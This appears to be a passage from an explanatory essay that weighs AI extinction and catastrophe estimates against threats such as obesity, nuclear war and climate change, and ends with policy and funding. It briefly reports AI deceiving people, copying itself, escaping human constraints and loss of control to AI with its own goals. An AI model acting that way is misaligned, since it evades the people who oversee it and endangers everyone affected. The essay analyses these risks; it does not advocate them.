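
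The share also depends on what counts as an AI catastrophe. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own. As in the 2008 survey, different forecasters could have counted the same deaths under different threats. A 67% share doesn't mean that work on AI could remove two-thirds of the danger, or that nothing else could. For example, an arms treaty might prevent a nuclear attack that a government had planned with AI.

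The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of this by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A global catastrophe would kill about 16 million times as many people as the 50 in this threshold, so forecasters can nearly agree that AI will do serious damage and still disagree deeply about whether it threatens civilisation.

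The institute also asked experts about the risk of democracies becoming authoritarian, which a ranking by deaths would not capture. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of those eight will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly.

### Ranking the dangers within AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 dangers from AI with one another, not with other threats. The University of Queensland announced the study in June, and researchers at MIT also worked on it. A group of 272 experts rated the dangers in three rounds in late 2025. They could read one another's reasons and revise their answers.

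Two dangers tied for the highest average severity. One was AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying itself, which the experts gave a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The other was a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems, which the experts gave a 16.6% chance of doing so.

Losses of $100 billion are enough to count as catastrophic here, so the threshold is closer to the institute's smaller disaster than to its global catastrophe. Even so, Saeri's experts seem more alarmed than the institute's panel. The panel gave the smaller disaster at most a one in four chance by 2031, and Saeri's experts gave almost as high a chance to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone. If the 18 dangers they put above 10% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%.

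That calculation exaggerates the difference, because the dangers overlap. A biological weapon designed with AI could be counted under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities". Unlike the institute, which reports medians, Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. They acknowledge that the kinds of harm they count as catastrophic may not be equivalent, since a permanent dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also note that small changes to the scale could move a danger across the 10% line.

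When the study's experts assumed that companies and governments would take practical precautions, the number of dangers above 10% fell from 18 to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 dangers stayed above 5%. By their estimates, ordinary precautions would help a good deal with most of the dangers but leave some of the worst ones high.

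The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks threats by how severe survey respondents expect them to be. Harm from AI ranked 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. Extreme weather ranked first over the ten-year period. The ranking doesn't show how far apart the threats are, so respondents may expect harm from AI to be nearly as severe as extreme weather or only a fraction as severe.

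### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

In December 2022, the medical journal *The Lancet* announced a commission on global threats to health. Its leaders included Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in the United States. They presented the results in Berlin on 11 October 2026.

The Commission measured threats in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the Commission modelled plausible best and worst futures for each threat from 2025 to 2100. The difference between the two is the loss that action could avoid. A disease that caused 30 billion DALYs in the worst case and 20 billion in the best would score 10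 billion, because the other 20 billion would be lost either way.

Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, lists 15 "major catastrophic" threats, each with more than a billion avoidable DALYs:

- **Illness and habits:** obesity, high blood pressure, smoking, high alcohol use, poor mental health and unhealthy ageing.
- **Infection and hunger:** natural pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and childhood malnutrition.
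- **Social and political causes:** low educational attainment, income inequality, conventional war and the collapse of international health aid.
- **The environment:** climate change and air pollution.

The Commission put the other two, malicious AI and nuclear war, in a separate class because it thought they could cause human extinction before 2100. It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely this century. It also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because nobody has made any yet and the danger is too hard to quantify.

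Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) gives scores for six of the threats.

| Threat | Avoidable loss, 2025 to 2100 (billion DALYs) |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear war | 9.35 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |

Covid-19 caused about 500 million DALYs, so obesity's score equals about 46 such pandemics. Obesity, which here includes poor diet and lack of exercise, scores so high because it affects a huge number of people for decades and because governments could do a lot about it. The scores can't be added together, as Dockrill points out. If a man who is overweight, smokes and has high blood pressure dies of a heart attack, his death could count towards all three.

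The climate score compares warming of about 1.8°C with warming of 4.4°C. It is low partly because it counts direct harms such as extreme heat and air pollution, but not drought, displacement or damage to mental health. It also leaves out harm after 2100, when much of the harm from a 4.4°C rise would occur.

The scores for AI and nuclear war also differ in kind from the others. People are already losing healthy years to obesity, and its score forecasts how many more they could keep. The AI score combines a small probability with an immense loss. Malicious AI will probably cause far fewer than the roughly 10 billion DALYs in its score, but it could cause hundreds of billions.

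The name "malicious AI" is misleading, because the class covers misalignment as well as misuse. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) quotes a passage in which the Commission includes "loss of control" to AI systems with goals of their own. The class also covers pathogens that people design with AI. Ord and the organisers of the 2022 tournament listed engineered pandemics separately, whereas the Commission's only other entry for pandemics is for natural ones. The Commission therefore counts as AI risk some of what earlier rankings counted as biological risk.

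### Probabilities from 2022

The Commission had no record of past extinctions to work from, so it used forecasts. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) takes its extinction figures for AI, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists, from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The report was published in October 2026, but these forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT. Cribb gives the forecasters' collective figure for extinction as 10%, which matches neither group's answer in the tournament.

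Forecasts that old are a weak basis for a new ranking, especially as both groups later underestimated AI's progress. But newer forecasts would not necessarily be higher. The tournament's AI specialists gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the institute's 2026 experts gave 10% even assuming rapid progress. In 2022, the specialists put the risk of extinction at a quarter of the risk of catastrophe. If the same ratio holds for the 2026 panel, its catastrophe figures of 2% and 10% imply extinction risks of 0.5% and 2.5%, close to the range the Commission used. The two panels had different members, so this comparison doesn't show that anyone's opinion stayed the same.

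### Turning probabilities into years of life

About 8 billion people are alive today. If they have 40 years left on average, extinction would take 320 billion years of life from them. The expected loss is 1.3 billion life-years if the chance of extinction is 0.4%, and 9.6 billion if it is 3%.

Changing the forecaster is therefore enough to move AI from below climate change to just above nuclear war in the Commission's table. At a probability of 10%, the expected loss is 32 billion life-years, well above obesity. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a probability higher than 10% for the next decade alone.

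The comparison so far understates the other threats relative to AI, because their scores include only the loss that action could avoid. In the next table, AI's score is also limited to avoidable loss.

| Chance of extinction from AI | All preventable | Half preventable | A tenth preventable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.3 billion | 0.6 billion | 0.1 billion |
| 3% | 9.6 billion | 4.8 billion | 1.0 billion |
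| 10% | 32 billion | 16 billion | 3.2 billion |

If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone but people can prevent only a tenth of that risk, working on it saves fewer life-years than improving education. The comparison depends on how many percentage points of risk people can remove, and each point equals 3.2 billion life-years. Work on AI would have to reduce the risk by 7.2 points to match obesity, but only by 0.6 points to match climate change, which is still more than the superforecasters' entire estimate of the risk.

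These totals cover everything that could be done about a threat, and no single programme would do it all. Shulman and Thornley cautiously assumed that their programme would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. A reduction of that size would save 320 million life-years, or about two-thirds of those lost in a Covid-19 pandemic. Whether such a programme would be better than a campaign against obesity depends on what each would cost.

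The assumption of 40 years per person also matters. Europa Press reports that action on nuclear war could avoid 133 million deaths along with the 9.35 billion DALYs, or 70 DALYs per death. This figure is higher partly because DALYs include illness among survivors, and partly because health researchers usually measure early death against an ideal lifespan rather than actual life expectancy. At 70 years per person, the two expected losses from AI become 2.2 billion and 17 billion.

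The Commission's AI score looks high compared with the forecasts. At 70 DALYs per person, 10.4 billion DALYs is equivalent to removing 1.9 percentage points of extinction risk, or 3.3 points at 40 DALYs per person. Either figure is several times the entire risk that superforecasters estimated. The score makes sense if it relies mainly on the AI specialists' forecasts, or if much of it comes from disasters that leave survivors, such as an engineered plague.

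Counting disasters that leave survivors can also change whether AI or nuclear war ranks higher. The table gives a rough calculation from the tournament's forecasts for extinction and for the death of more than a tenth of humanity. It shows the expected loss in billions of life-years, again counting 40 years per death, for different death tolls in a catastrophe short of extinction.

| Share killed if some survive | Superforecasters: AI | Superforecasters: nuclear war | Experts: AI | Experts: nuclear war |
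|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 4.1 |
| 30% | 2.9 | 4.0 | 18.2 | 8.9 |

By the superforecasters' estimates, AI and nuclear war are about equally serious, though nuclear war is more serious if a typical nuclear war kills three people in ten. By the experts' estimates, AI remains much more serious. The superforecasters put the extinction risk from AI five times as high as that from nuclear war, so a ranking by extinction risk alone would hide how close they consider the two threats overall.

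### Counting later generations

These totals leave out the people who would never be born if humanity died out. Thorstad's model, which assumes the same extinction risk in every century, is a cautious way to include them.

A century with 8 billion people alive contains 800 billion life-years. The superforecasters put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at about 1%. If the risk stayed at 1% a century, surviving this century would give humanity an expected 100 more, or 80 trillion life-years. A 0.4% chance of losing those to AI is an expected loss of 320 billion life-years. That is about 14 times obesity's score and more than the 246 billion DALYs that the Commission expects all disease and injury to cause by 2100.

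Ord put the total risk at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, which is 25 times the superforecasters' figure for AI. But if the total risk stays at one in six every century, surviving this one gains an average of only six centuries, or 4.8 trillion life-years. The expected loss from AI is then 480 billion life-years, only 1.5 times the loss calculated from the superforecasters' figures.

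The two results are similar because the total risk cancels out. In this model, the expected loss from AI equals AI's share of the extinction risk times one century of human life. That share is 40% using the superforecasters' figures and 60% using Ord's. Someone who counts future generations can therefore rank AI far above obesity without thinking the danger is high. Even if only a tenth of the AI risk were preventable, the gain would be at least 32 billion life-years.

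This comparison favors AI risk, however, because it counts effects beyond 2100 only for AI. If better education now made life 1% better in each of the next 100 centuries, the gain would be worth as much as 800 billion life-years, more than removing the whole AI risk. It is hard to believe that the effects of schooling last 10,000 years, but the same question applies to climate change, whose long-term effects are much more plausible.

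### The September warnings and public opinion

Hubinger published his estimate of more than 10% on X. Jacob Coxon, a colleague at Anthropic, resigned the same day and warned that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Anderson points out that Hubinger's figure for ten years is more than three times what the Commission's AI specialists gave for the rest of the century.

Other well-known estimates are harder to compare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI, and Elon Musk has put the chance of "annihilation" at 20%. Things could go very badly without humanity dying out, so Amodei's estimate could be consistent with a risk of extinction much lower than Musk's 20%.

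Hubinger's job gives him a better view of the latest models and their faults than most people have, so his warning deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but it is still a personal judgement rather than a measurement. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right.

The public seems less worried than the superforecasters, at least about the smaller disasters. In the institute's survey, members of the public gave a 35% chance that AI would cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the superforecasters' 70%. The survey closed three months before the September warnings.

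Ball complained that journalists had accepted the Anthropic researchers' claims too readily. Health researchers and forecasting panels who don't work for AI companies also take extinction seriously, which partly answers his complaint. But their figures are not entirely independent of the field, because the Commission took its higher figure from AI specialists.

### What governments are doing

On 12 June, two days after the institute's survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. In that survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order didn't count because both models had already been released.

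On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's term for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

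Members of Congress want to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

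China's leaders are hearing similar warnings. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not set policy, but it makes it harder to argue that only Americans worry about extinction and that China would not reciprocate any American restraint.

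### Whether AI risk is still neglected

Charitable funders judge how neglected a subject is by the money and work devoted to it. Attention is only a rough guide to those, so AI risk could still be neglected even though presidents, senators and the Communist Party's main journal are all discussing it.

Judging by charitable spending, nuclear war already looked more neglected than AI, and the Commission's scores strengthen that case because they are almost the same for the two threats. Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget alone is about 21 times what charities gave to nuclear security in an average year from 2014 to 2020. A donor who trusts the Commission's scores and thinks the two problems are equally tractable should give the next dollar to nuclear security.

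Relative to its expected harm, AI still gets very little funding compared with climate change. The world spends over $1 trillion a year on climate for every billion DALYs in its score, while Coefficient Giving spends about $100 million a year on AI safety for every billion in AI's. This gap of more than 10,000-fold is exaggerated because the climate total includes commercial investment and the climate score omits some harm. Using the superforecasters' 0.4% estimate lowers AI's expected loss to 1.3 billion life-years, but the gap is still more than 1,000-fold.

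Money is also a poor measure of what political attention could achieve. A law that made companies test their models properly might cost the government little and reduce the risk more than another billion dollars in grants. So far, that attention has produced few binding rules in the United States. The accord's commitments are voluntary, so the companies can abandon them, and none of the three proposals in Congress had become law by 4 December.
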